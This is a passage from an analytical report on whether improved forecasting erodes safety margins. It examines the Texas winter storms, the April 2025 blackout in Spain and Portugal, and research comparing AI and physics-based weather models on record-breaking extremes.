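In a hypothetical fleet of 100 plants of 800 MW, each with a 10% chance of being out, the average outage is 8,000 MW, close to what ERCOT assumed for a normal winter. If the plants fail independently, the standard deviation (σ) is 2,400 MW. An outage of 34,000 MW would then be almost 11 standard deviations above the average, which is practically impossible. If the correlation between plants (ρ) is 0.1, σ rises to about 7,900 MW and the same outage is 3.3 standard deviations above the average.

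Even this probably understates the danger. Plant failures may be almost uncorrelated in mild weather but strongly correlated in severe cold, so an analyst who measures the correlation over mild winters will underestimate it for severe cold.

Extra plants are also less useful when they share the weakness of the existing ones. The 34,000 MW lost was about 41% of the capacity that ERCOT had counted on. If the same share of a larger fleet had failed, Texas would have needed roughly 131,000 MW of capacity, nearly 60% more than it had, to meet demand of 76,819 MW. Protecting plants and gas wells against the cold reduces the share that fails, and is likely to be much cheaper than building another 48,000 MW. A largest-loss floor like Elia's would not have covered the outage either. The largest nuclear unit in Texas is about 1,350 MW, so the outage equaled the loss of about 25 such units.

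### Did a better forecast thin the margin?

The lower demand forecast might look like an example of erosion, but the case fails all three tests.

ERCOT's expected peak fell by 7.3%, but there is no sign that its forecasting had improved. Neither ERCOT nor NERC linked the drop to smaller forecast errors. The new figure was based on average weather at the winter peaks of 2004–2018 and an economic forecast from April 2020, early in the pandemic. Estimated demand in February 2021 was 33% above the new figure and would have been 23% above the old one. The weather forecasts did work well. ERCOT knew in early February that an arctic front was coming and sent plant owners a cold-weather notice for 8 February, but a week is too short to winterise a power plant.

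The physical buffer had not shrunk either. Expected capacity rose by about 1,300 MW between the two winters, and the margin increased because planners used a lower demand forecast. A higher forecast might have encouraged investors to build more plants, but the margin was already well above the reference level under the old forecast, and a revision made months before the winter would have come too late for most new plants.

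Finally, the revision was small compared with the shortfall. If Texas had built another 4,558 MW, the full size of the revision, and every new plant had run throughout the storm, ERCOT would still have had to cut more than 15,000 MW of demand at the worst point. If the new plants had failed at the same rate as the others, they would have supplied only about 2,700 MW.

The losses came from a common cause that ERCOT had largely left out of its extreme case. That cause was already documented, so this is not quite unknown model error. FERC and NERC counted February 2021 as the fourth time in ten years that cold had endangered the grid in this part of the country, and they had recommended winter protection after earlier events. By using a short record, ERCOT left a known danger unmeasured, much as the consumer-goods manufacturer did by leaving out 2020.

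The high margin may still have encouraged complacency. An ERCOT official admitted in 2021 that "we failed to communicate what the potential risks were" (Utility Dive). ERCOT added more extreme scenarios to its assessments, but its most extreme demand figure for the next winter was 72,772 MW (S&P Global, 2021), about 4,000 MW below the demand estimate for Uri. A year later, ERCOT (2022) used average weather from 2007 to 2021 to forecast a normal winter peak of 67,398 MW, slightly higher than the extreme figure it had used before Uri.

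### Later storms

| Event | Unplanned outages at the worst point (MW) | Largest day-ahead under-forecast by any operator | Demand cut by operators (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uri, February 2021 | 61,305 | 11.8% | 23,418 |
| Elliott, December 2022 | 90,500 | 12.5% | 5,400 |
| January 2025 storms | 71,022 | 9.2% | 0 |

These figures come from FERC and NERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events* (2025) and cover different areas. The Elliott figure covers part of the eastern grid, while the January 2025 figure covers most of the eastern grid and Texas. The total outage is therefore a poor measure of the harm. Operators cut about 38 MW of demand for every 100 MW of missing capacity in Uri, but only 6 MW in Elliott.

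Demand forecasts have improved, though not steadily. The worst error in the storms of January 2024 was 14%, larger than in Elliott. In January 2025, operators' errors at peak demand were all below 3%. The Southeastern operator's error at the peak fell from 4.7% in Elliott to 0.5% in January 2025. It had added wind speed to its forecasting model, but credited the improvement mostly to its staff's experience. An operator in the Carolinas and Virginia reduced its peak error from 10% to under 0.5%.

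Load cuts decreased as forecast errors fell, whereas one might expect them to increase if better forecasts had eroded protection. But the weather was also milder. In the Southeast, temperatures dropped by an average of 35°F within 12 hours during Elliott, compared with 18°F in the harshest storms of January 2025. In Texas, freezing weather lasted 6.4 days on average in Uri and 1.7 days in 2025. Plants were also better prepared. Texas outages peaked at 13,990 MW in January 2025, less than half the 34,290 MW in Uri. Freezing caused 18% of the outages with a known cause in January 2025, compared with 44% in Uri, although operators had identified causes for only 42% of the 2025 outages. These figures suggest that freezing had become a weaker common cause of outages, but three storms aren't enough to separate the effect of preparation from that of milder weather.

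Several operators used forecasts to add buffer before the storms arrived. The Southeastern operator scheduled every available plant. MISO used a new model of forecast uncertainty to justify increasing its short-term reserve, which it could do without declaring an emergency. The logic is the same as in Belgium's daily sizing. But FERC and NERC describe only the increases on risky days and don't say whether MISO held less on calm ones, so protection against shocks on calm days may be unchanged.

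PJM, which runs the grid from the mid-Atlantic coast to parts of the Midwest, took a "risk-based approach" to its demand forecast, and the forecast was too high for a few hours. A deliberately high forecast works as a buffer because the operator schedules more plants than it expects to need. An analyst could easily remove this buffer later by correcting the bias to make the forecast more accurate, and the reserve requirement would not change.

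### Winter Storm Fern

Winter Storm Fern was another long test of these preparations in late January 2026. PJM forecast that demand would exceed its winter record of about 147 GW, according to its market monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026). Demand peaked at about 140 GW (PJM, *Cold Weather Operations*, 2026), so the forecast peak was at least 5% too high. PJM suggested that the temperature forecasts may have been much too low and that closed buildings may have used less power.

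This error is large compared with PJM's usual performance. Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, put the average error at peak hours for January 2026 at 1.87%, even though the month included much of the storm. At a demand of 140 GW, that is about 2.6 GW, whereas the error in the forecast peak was at least 7 GW. A planner who looked only at the monthly average would have badly underestimated how large the error could be in the hours that mattered most.

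Demand was lower than forecast, which more than made up for PJM's higher than expected outages. RTO Insider reported that outages averaged 18–19 GW, when PJM had expected 15.9 GW. PJM had enough generation for its customers, its reserves and exports to its neighbours. If demand had instead exceeded the forecast by 7 GW, PJM would have needed about 9–10 GW more than it had planned for.

Cold was still a common cause of lost output. Grid Strategies, a consultancy, found that PJM's gas plants produced 62,823 MW at peak demand, 82% of what planners had credited them with. Outages and reduced output were among the main reasons for the shortfall. Gas fell 14,000 MW short, compared with 2,251 MW for wind.

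The storm also tested the buffer of stored fuel. The planning margin is calculated for one peak hour, so it does not show whether fuel will last for two weeks. New England's plants burned about half of the region's stored oil in late January and early February, according to RTO Insider. PJM restricted the use of oil on some days to save it for the peaks it had forecast. Rationing a fixed stock this way depends more on forecasting when the peaks will come than on forecasting their exact height.

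Power Magazine counted 26 energy emergency alerts during Fern, two of them at the highest level, and quoted NERC's president, Jim Robb, calling it "a near-miss event". Operators still avoided planned blackouts, as Howland (2026) reported in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*. Whether outages fell depends on which earlier storms are used for comparison. In their September 2026 review of Fern and the storm that followed it, FERC and NERC found that outages were lower than in storms before January 2025 but "comparable in magnitude" to those of that month.

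FERC attributed the result to lessons from earlier storms, early scheduling of plants, new cold-weather standards, and emergency orders from the Secretary of Energy that made more capacity available. It listed demand forecasting among the things that still needed to improve. The review therefore gives little evidence that better forecasts saved the grid in 2026, and no evidence that they had weakened it.

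### Texas reserves after 2021

ERCOT came through Fern without declaring an emergency or asking customers to use less power. As in PJM, demand was lower than forecast, because cloud cover kept some areas warmer and many schools and businesses were closed. Fern therefore did not fully test the changes ERCOT has made since Uri.

ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) lists those changes. Power plants and transmission facilities must now be protected against extreme weather, and ERCOT planned at least 450 inspections for the winter. Some plants keep extra fuel on site. ERCOT can start plants earlier, and it has increased the reserve that responds when a plant fails unexpectedly. Batteries also provide quick power, and they supplied 3,800 MW at peak times in January 2025.

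ERCOT increased its reserve over the same period that it worked to improve its demand forecasts and began using four separate weather models. Its account of the storm doesn't give the size or cost of the larger reserve. The 2021 disaster had shown how much harm a shortage could do, and this seems to have mattered more to ERCOT than any saving from smaller forecast errors.

It is less clear whether newer methods will trim the reserve again. In December 2025, ERCOT introduced a market design that chooses reserves and energy production together in real time and makes better use of batteries. This should lower the cost of the same amount of reserve, but it won't necessarily reduce the amount. A probabilistic method can also produce a higher reserve requirement, as it did in the Texas test by Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues.

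ERCOT now estimates the probability of an emergency in addition to using fixed scenarios. For February 2026, it put that probability at 1.13% (ERCOT, 2026). The estimate describes whether the grid has enough capacity, and does not set the operating reserve. It also depends on how well the model links cold, fuel and plant failures. If, for example, there is a one in twenty chance that the model misses such a link, and a one in ten chance of an emergency if it does, the formula from Ord and colleagues gives a probability of about 1.6%. Nearly a third of that comes from the possible flaw.

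Planning margins may shrink in the coming years regardless of any change in forecasting. Robb told Congress in *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026) that electricity demand was growing faster than supply, and called this the central challenge for reliability. If another winter storm causes blackouts after margins have fallen, investigators will need to separate the effect of demand growth from the effect of any cuts operators made to margins because their forecasts had improved.

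## The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

Unlike the Texas grid, which ran short of power plants that could work in the cold, the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal had generating capacity to spare when it collapsed on 28 April 2025. It had too little usable equipment for holding its voltage down. The day was a mild, sunny Monday, and Spain was exporting about 5 GW. At 12:33 more than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, and the outage lasted up to 16 hours in parts of Spain.

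### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a line. Spain's main transmission lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV). If the voltage rises too high, generators disconnect to protect their equipment. Frequency is nearly the same across a grid, but voltage varies from place to place, so operators must be able to control it in every region.

They do this mainly with reactive power. On an alternating-current grid, some equipment stores energy in electric or magnetic fields for part of each cycle, then returns it. This back-and-forth flow is called reactive power and is measured in megavars (Mvar). It delivers no net energy, but a local surplus raises the voltage and a local shortage lowers it. Long lines produce reactive power when they carry little electricity and absorb it when they carry a lot. High voltage is therefore most common when demand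 is low and solar panels supply many customers locally.

Spain had three main ways to absorb a surplus:

- Large nuclear, gas and coal plants could absorb more as the voltage rose and less as it fell. This is dynamic voltage control.
- Shunt reactors, which are large coils, absorb reactive power while they are connected. Control-room staff switched them by hand.
- Most wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output.

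The fixed proportion depends on the plant's power factor, pf. If P is the useful power it produces, the reactive power Q is

Q = P × √(1 − pf²) ÷ pf

The Spanish rules set a power factor limit of 0.98, at which reactive power is about 20% of active power. If a solar farm at that limit cuts its output by 100 MW, it absorbs about 20 Mvar less reactive power, even if the voltage is already too high.

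These plants could have controlled voltage better. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, noted that Spain had long required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control but had never used that capability. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, planned to start using it in the last quarter of 2025.

The gap between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which generators disconnect is also a buffer. Most of Europe limits the 400 kV network to 420 kV. Spain allowed up to 435 kV for short periods, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Spain's buffer was therefore between zero and 5 kV, compared with 15–20 kV under the 420 kV limit.

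### How many plants were controlling voltage

Midday electricity prices for 28 April were zero or negative, so few gas plants could have made money by running. On such days Red Eléctrica pays some of them to run anyway. A committee of the Gobierno de España, the Spanish government, reconstructed the schedule in its June 2025 report. Some accounts mention ten plants and others eleven because they count different things:

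| Thermal plants able to control voltage | Planned for midday | Running at 12:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled for dynamic voltage control | 10 | 9 |
| Scheduled by the operator for another reason | 1 | 1 |
| Running because the market chose them | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 11 |

Eleven was the lowest number on any day of 2025 up to the report. Twelve ran on 13 days, and more than twelve ran on the remaining days.

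The missing plant, one of two that Red Eléctrica had scheduled in the southwest, broke down on the evening of 27 April. Red Eléctrica used another plant for a few hours but let it stop at 9:00 the next morning. The company told the committee that voltages had been adequate until then, that it had forecast adequate voltages for the following hours, and that the area had enough other resources.

The committee identified nine earlier days with a similar number of plants in the area and no voltage problems. Nine days is a short record for judging the risk of a rare failure. Even if each such day had a one in four chance of serious trouble, all nine would pass without any about 7.5% of the time.

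There had also been a warning on 22 April, when a voltage surge disconnected some large industrial customers and several substations that served power plants. Red Eléctrica attributed the surge to several events that were each common but happened to coincide, including the small number of conventional plants running. The ministry received this explanation shortly before 11:00 on 28 April.

### From oscillations to collapse

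Voltages began to vary more widely at about 10:30 that morning but stayed within the permitted range. Two oscillations followed, in which power and voltage rose and fell across the grid every few seconds. The committee linked the first to a solar plant in Badajoz whose output was swinging by about 70%. The second was a familiar pattern in which the grids of Spain and Portugal oscillate against those of central Europe.

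Red Eléctrica and its French counterpart followed their agreed procedure. They reduced exports to France, and Red Eléctrica reconnected lines it had switched off. These steps stopped the oscillations but left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Red Eléctrica had disconnected some shunt reactors when the oscillations briefly lowered the voltage. It reconnected five between 12:26 and 12:28, but only about 58% of its reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a European inquiry's presentation.

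| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | First oscillation |
| 12:19–12:22 | Second oscillation |
| 12:26 | Red Eléctrica orders another thermal plant in the south to start, for 14:00 |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts rising as large renewable plants begin to cut output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
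| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:30 | The grid is dead |

The 500 MW cut alone could have removed up to about 100 Mvar of absorption. Each disconnection removed more absorption and reduced the load on more lines, so the voltage rose further and triggered the next disconnection. Small rooftop solar systems, which the operator could neither see nor control, also disconnected. The grid lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds. The thermal plant that Red Eléctrica had called on needed an hour and a half to start.

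### Protection against a different failure

Spain sized its reserve to cover the loss of its largest nuclear unit, which required 1,000–1,100 MW. Belgium's largest-loss floor works similarly. Just before the collapse, the Spanish operator had more than 7,000 MW of upward reserve, almost three times the generation that the grid then lost. Most of it would have taken up to 15 minutes to respond, but the main problem was that it could replace missing power without lowering the high voltage that was causing generators to disconnect.

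| Protection | State on 28 April | Use against the voltage surge |
|---|---|---|
| Upward reserve | Over 7,000 MW, about seven times the requirement | Replaces lost power but does not stop high-voltage disconnections |
| Inertia, the spinning mass that slows changes in frequency | 2.3 seconds, against a recommended 2 | More would not have kept Spain in step with Europe, according to the European panel's simulations |
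| Automatic cuts to demand | Worked as designed | May have raised the voltage by unloading lines |
| Shunt reactors | About 58% in use | Suitable, but too slow to switch by hand |
| Voltage-controlling plants | 11 running | Suitable, but absorbed less than the operator expected |

The automatic cuts in demand, a defence against falling frequency, may have made the voltage problem worse. Engineers had designed the defence plans mainly for shortages of generation.

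An operator can therefore exceed its reserve target by a wide margin and barely reduce the risk of a blackout. Suppose a grid has a 0.1% chance each year of a blackout from a power shortage and a 0.5% chance of one from high voltage. Adding enough reserve to cut the shortage risk to 0.01% would lower the total only from about 0.6% to 0.51%.

### Who was responsible?

The government's committee found three main causes: too little dynamic voltage control, the oscillations and their side effects, and generators that disconnected, some of them apparently too early. It did not determine how much of the shortage of voltage control came from scheduling too few plants and how much from poor performance by the plants that were running. Sara Aagesen, the minister who chaired the committee, said that either or both could have contributed, according to La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain presents the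 report on the causes* (2025).

A day later, the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, argued in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that events had far exceeded the N-1 criterion, the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any single element. It also blamed plants that failed to absorb the required reactive power and generators that disconnected while voltages were still within permitted limits. The grid did lose far more than one element, but the losses were not independent, because high voltage linked them much as cold linked the plant failures in Texas.

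It is hard to tell whether some disconnections were justified. Just before the first disconnection, at Granada, Red Eléctrica measured 418 kV, well within the limits. The owner of the connection said that its protection had correctly detected excessive voltage on the 220 kV side of a transformer. The two readings could both be right if the transformer adjusted too slowly to the rising voltage, but the committee found signs that the protection had acted too early.

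Red Eléctrica had also assumed when scheduling that every plant would meet its obligations. The companies replied that their thermal plants had behaved as they did on other days. Some had called the control centre that morning about the voltage swings, and several pointed to disturbances earlier in the year. AELEC, the association of large utilities, supplied transcripts of control-room calls for a study by INESC TEC (2025), a Portuguese research institute. The researchers called their conclusions preliminary and said a fuller analysis needed data only Red Eléctrica held. Access to evidence was still in dispute in April 2026, when a member of the Congreso de los Diputados (2026), Spain's lower house, asked the head of Iberdrola España whether all the transcripts should be made public.

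The two sides' claims are compatible. Plants may have routinely fallen short, and on other days more plants may have made up for it. In that case, the extra plants were an unplanned buffer against poor performance, a risk nobody had included in the calculation. One plant in the south seems to have been an exception. The committee found that it had responded properly to an earlier surge, but that its absorption on 28 April was unrelated to the voltage.

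The European panel, led by experts from Austria and Hungary, published its findings in March 2026. Its 49 members included one from Red Eléctrica and three from the Spanish regulator (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, 2026). The panel concluded that many interacting factors caused the blackout. Several large conventional plants had met their reactive power targets less than 75% of the time, and the rules imposed no financial penalty for missing them. The panel also criticised the fixed power factor of renewable plants, the manual switching of reactors, Spain's high voltage limit and faulty protection settings.

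The panel expressly declined to assign responsibility for the blackout, but Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia (2026), told shareholders that the panel had confirmed that the operator did not fail. Redeia also called the blackout unforeseeable, which is only partly right. A cascade of high-voltage disconnections had never before blacked out a European grid, but most of the contributing factors were known. Engineers at the UK Energy Research Centre judged in *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) that the conditions were difficult but should have been manageable. They also noted that Red Eléctrica had asked for better voltage control from renewables and was still waiting for the regulator's approval.

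### Did a forecast reduce the buffer?

The blackout fails the first test for erosion. Neither the government's committee nor the European panel listed better forecasting among the causes, and there is no sign that Red Eléctrica's forecasts had improved. Economía Digital reported in *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) that the regulator, CNMC, later cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for 2025 by 84%, partly because of forecasting failures.

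On the second test, the number of voltage-controlling plants fell, and Red Eléctrica cited a forecast when it explained why it had not kept a replacement running. But the number first fell because of a breakdown. The operator also did not claim that its forecasts had become more accurate, though trust in a forecast can reduce a buffer without any such improvement.

On the third test, the smaller buffer probably made the outcome worse. The panel's simulations showed that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade. It is less clear whether the missing plant would have been enough, because although it was in the right part of the country, it might have underperformed as the other plants did.

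### The cost of more voltage control

Red Eléctrica has since run the grid in what it calls reinforced operation. It schedules more plants that can control voltage and makes solar plants change their output more gradually. According to Ara's *Red Eléctrica estimates the cost of reinforcing the electrical system* (2025), the company was keeping more than twenty gas plants available by October 2025, whereas six had been running when the grid collapsed.

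Voltages became steadier after the blackout. One company compared the weeks before and after for the government's committee and found an improvement even at the same levels of solar output and conventional generation, so the number of plants can't explain all of it. More gradual changes in solar output and better compliance by plant operators, who now expected closer scrutiny, may have helped.

The operator put the extra cost at €422 million from May to October 2025, or 2.34% of the system's total costs, in Red Eléctrica's *‘Reinforced’ scheduling accounts for 2.34% of total electricity system costs* (2025). Later estimates are much higher and vary widely:

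- €2,680 million, from the power industry and the employers' federation, in Economía Digital's *El sector eléctrico y CEOE critican un sobrecoste de 2.680 millones* (2026), published in July
- €3,570 million, in El Español's *La 'operación reforzada' de Redeia encarece 3.570 millones la factura* (2026), published in early September
- more than €1,000 million, in El Español's *Las eléctricas rechazan el tope al gas* (2026), published later that month

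Much of the disagreement is probably about which costs to attribute to the new policy. Spain's total bill for changing plant schedules to keep the grid secure was already rising before the blackout, from €724 million in 2021 to €2,057 million in 2024. It reached €3,347 million in 2025, according to Red Eléctrica's *Medidas para reducir el coste de las restricciones técnicas* (2026). The operator says reinforced operation was a minor part of the 2025 total. Still, the bill rose by €1,290 million that year, compared with an average of about €444 million a year over the previous three years.

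Even the operator's lower figure is about €840 million a year. The economy ministry estimated the blackout's economic impact at up to €800 million, according to El Cronista. On these figures, reinforced operation would pay for itself only if it prevented about one such blackout a year. The ministry's estimate may leave out deaths and other harm, so preventing fewer blackouts might be enough to justify the cost. Spain still has a strong reason to look for cheaper voltage control, such as using the capability that renewable plants already have and switching reactors automatically, both of which the European panel recommended.

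Redeia intends to continue reinforced operation until the approved measures are in place and it is more certain that plants will comply. The utilities argue that the policy has no legal basis. El Español's *Competencia no logra avanzar en el traslado del coste* (2026) reports that in November 2026 CNMC had still not settled how to pass the cost on to consumers, a year after the government asked it for changes. The regulator cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment partly to penalise it for using so much gas to stabilise the grid, so the operator now has a financial reason to run fewer of the plants it added after the blackout.

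## AI weather forecasts and record-breaking weather

Grid operators predict wind power, solar power and demand partly from weather forecasts, so a change in weather forecasting affects many buffers at once. Since 2022, AI models have overtaken the best physics-based models on most measures of average accuracy. But buffers matter most on unusual days, when a model with smaller average errors may not be more accurate. Researchers have tested this for record-breaking weather. They did not study whether anyone has cut reserves because of better forecasts.

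### Two kinds of weather model

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and starts from an estimate of the current weather. It then solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture in small time steps, and approximates clouds and other processes smaller than a grid cell. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 studies that compare data-driven models with physics-based ones. They estimate that physics-based forecasting has gained roughly one extra day of useful forecast per decade.

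Most AI models contain no equations of this kind. Their developers start from a reconstruction of past weather, usually ERA5, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining old observations with a physics-based model. They give a neural network the state of the atmosphere at one moment, have it predict the state six or twelve hours later, and adjust the network to reduce its errors. They repeat this over about four decades of weather. To forecast several days ahead, the model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

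GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, was more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's main physics-based forecast, on 90% of 1,380 measures. The equations behind HRES apply to any temperature or wind speed, although its approximations may work less well in extreme conditions. The relationships in an AI model come from past weather and are not guaranteed to hold in conditions more extreme than those in the past data.

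### How an average hides the tail

If f is the share of cases in which the weather breaks a record, then

overall squared error = (1 − f) × squared error in ordinary cases + f × squared error in record cases

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, counted 162,751 cases in 2020 when the temperature broke a local heat record. They checked 244,450 land grid cells twice a day, so f, the share of checks that found a broken record, was about 0.09%.

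Suppose an old model has a typical error of 2°C in ordinary cases and 3°C in record heat, while a new one has errors of 1.8°C and 5°C. The overall error falls from 2.0°C to about 1.8°C. A buffer proportional to that error would shrink by nearly 10%, although the error in record heat has grown by two thirds. The buffer could fail in every record case and still meet even a 99.9% coverage target, provided it held in nearly all the others.

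*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, another AI model, predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the few storms that turned suddenly.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Case studies of single events have had mixed results. Messori and colleagues cite one study of the February 2021 Texas freeze in which an AI model matched an American physics-based model a day ahead but was clearly worse a week ahead. In another study of the same freeze, two AI models beat HRES at several lead times.

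Zhang and colleagues therefore tested forecasts of all the records broken in 2020. They took the previous record for each location and calendar month from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, then compared forecasts from HRES and three AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Besides the heat records, the year had 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

Across all 2020 weather, the three AI models beat HRES on wind speed at nearly every lead time, and GraphCast and FuXi beat it on temperature at most lead times. But HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in short-range forecasts. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2018 weather.

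The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Each model's forecasts seemed to be loosely capped near the most extreme value in its training data. The models also tended to fail on the same events, possibly because they shared training data. Averaging several of them would therefore add less protection than averaging models that failed independently, much as extra power plants with the same weakness to cold would have added little in Texas.

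### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They simulated one by retraining an AI model called FourCastNet on data without the strongest tropical cyclones, then testing it on storms of that strength.

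They prepared five versions of the training data:

- the full ERA5 record for 1979–2015
- the record without any moment when air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data
- a control of the same size, with a random quarter of the data removed but every strong storm kept
- the record without strong storms in the western Pacific
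- the record without strong storms in the North Atlantic

They trained five models on each version, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. They classed a storm as Category 5 if its pressure was below 970 hPa, since lower pressure means a stronger storm.

The models trained on the full record and those trained on the control data forecast the storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. The models trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When Sun and colleagues started these models from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the models predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts showed a moderate storm, with no sign that anything was wrong. Yet these models were about as accurate as the others on global weather and weak storms, so the usual scores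 would not have revealed the failure.

The models did better when only one ocean's strong storms were left out of training. They could still predict some of the intensification there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as models trained on the full record. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure didn't help, probably because different physical processes drive them. Whether an event breaks a local record is therefore a poor guide to whether it is new to a model. It matters more whether the training data include a physically similar event from any region.

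The test was severe, since a future record storm might exceed the storms in the training data by much less than a Category 5 storm exceeds a Category 2. Sun and colleagues also retrained only FourCastNet, an older model. They expect newer models to share the weakness because those models learn in the same basic way.

### Was the test on records fair?

Several replies to Zhang and colleagues appeared in 2026. Their main objection is that HRES and the AI models predict different things. HRES calculates one possible future, which may include an extreme. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible futures, which is nearly always milder than the worst of them.

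Suppose the best possible forecast for tomorrow is an average of 38°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the record is 40°C. The record is broken on about 16% of such days, and the temperature on those days averages 41°C. A perfect forecast of the average looks 3°C too low when an analyst scores only the record days. On days that beat the record by at least 2°C, it looks almost 5°C too low. Some of the growing error that Zhang and colleagues found could arise this way, even if nothing limits how high a temperature the models can predict.

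Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They also scored cases in which both HRES and GraphCast predicted a record, and checked how well each model distinguished records from non-records. HRES still performed better.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, converted each forecast into probabilities, using the weather that had followed similar forecasts. After this conversion, GraphCast gave more information about records than HRES for every variable and lead time they tested. They fitted the conversion to the same year they scored, so the result shows what the forecasts could offer after correction. An operator who uses the raw temperature forecast from a model like GraphCast would still be unprepared for a record.

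Zhang later joined some of these critics in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They found that the AI models mostly erred by missing records, while HRES mostly erred by raising false alarms. How the models rank depends on how heavily a score penalises each type of error. One score they used can count a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss.

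For many buffers, though, a miss does more harm than a false alarm, since a false alarm wastes a day's reserve and a miss can cause a blackout. Messori and colleagues describe a study that compared HRES with ECMWF's own AI model, taking the costs of both errors into account. HRES tended to be more valuable where protection is cheap relative to the loss it prevents, and the AI model where protection is expensive.

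### Where the latest AI models stand

Forecasters can avoid the problem of averages with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles.

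This result contradicts the idea that AI models are generally worse at record heat, with two qualifications. A simple statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, although the corrected ensemble predicted too many records. At 5,778 weather stations, 50–52% of records were hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. An operator who prepared for the hottest AI forecast would have underestimated about half of those records.

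Wessel and colleagues also defined records using data up to 2017, but WeatherNext 2's training data extended to 2021, so it may have included precedents for some of the records. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by defining records using data from 1979–2021. It tested four AI ensembles on 2022 with a score that penalises both misses and false alarms. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based one on heat records and 34–41% better on cold records. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. Three of the four also did better on wind records, but two of those lost this advantage for the most extreme winds at longer range.

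About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in forecasting heat records two days ahead came from cases in which no record occurred, because it gave fewer false alarms. When a record did occur, its error was about 3% larger than that of the physics-based ensemble. An operator could use such a forecast to hold less reserve on ordinary days but would be no better protected on days of record heat. For the most extreme cold records, however, WeatherNext 2 roughly halved the error score on the events themselves.

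Evidence on the most extreme heat is limited. Only 28 cases in 2022 exceeded the old heat record by more than two standard deviations of the local yearly highs, and some of them probably belonged to the same heatwave. Researchers also can't be sure which records were broken, because datasets disagree. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational data, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

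*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 predicted the location of about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025 better than the physics-based ensemble did, but it underestimated their peak winds.

| Type of extreme | Latest AI models compared with physics-based models |
|---|---|
| Record heat | Better overall, largely through fewer false alarms in some models |
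| Record cold | Mostly better, including on the events themselves |
| Record wind | Mixed, and weaker at longer range |
| Tropical cyclones | Better on location, worse on peak wind |
| Extreme rain | Mixed |

In November 2026, Messori and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about AI, finding that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking weather better. But their formal review excluded preprints, including the new ensemble studies.

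### Hybrids and simulated extremes

Messori and colleagues found some of the largest and most consistent gains in hybrids, which combine machine learning with a physics-based model. One hybrid, NeuralGCM, solves the large-scale equations of motion and uses a neural network for the rest. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) describes earlier tests in which researchers warmed the sea surface in the model. NeuralGCM reproduced several expected effects at 1°C and 2°C of warming but departed from physics-based expectations at 4°C. Adding physics therefore seems to extend the range of conditions in which a model works, without removing the limit.

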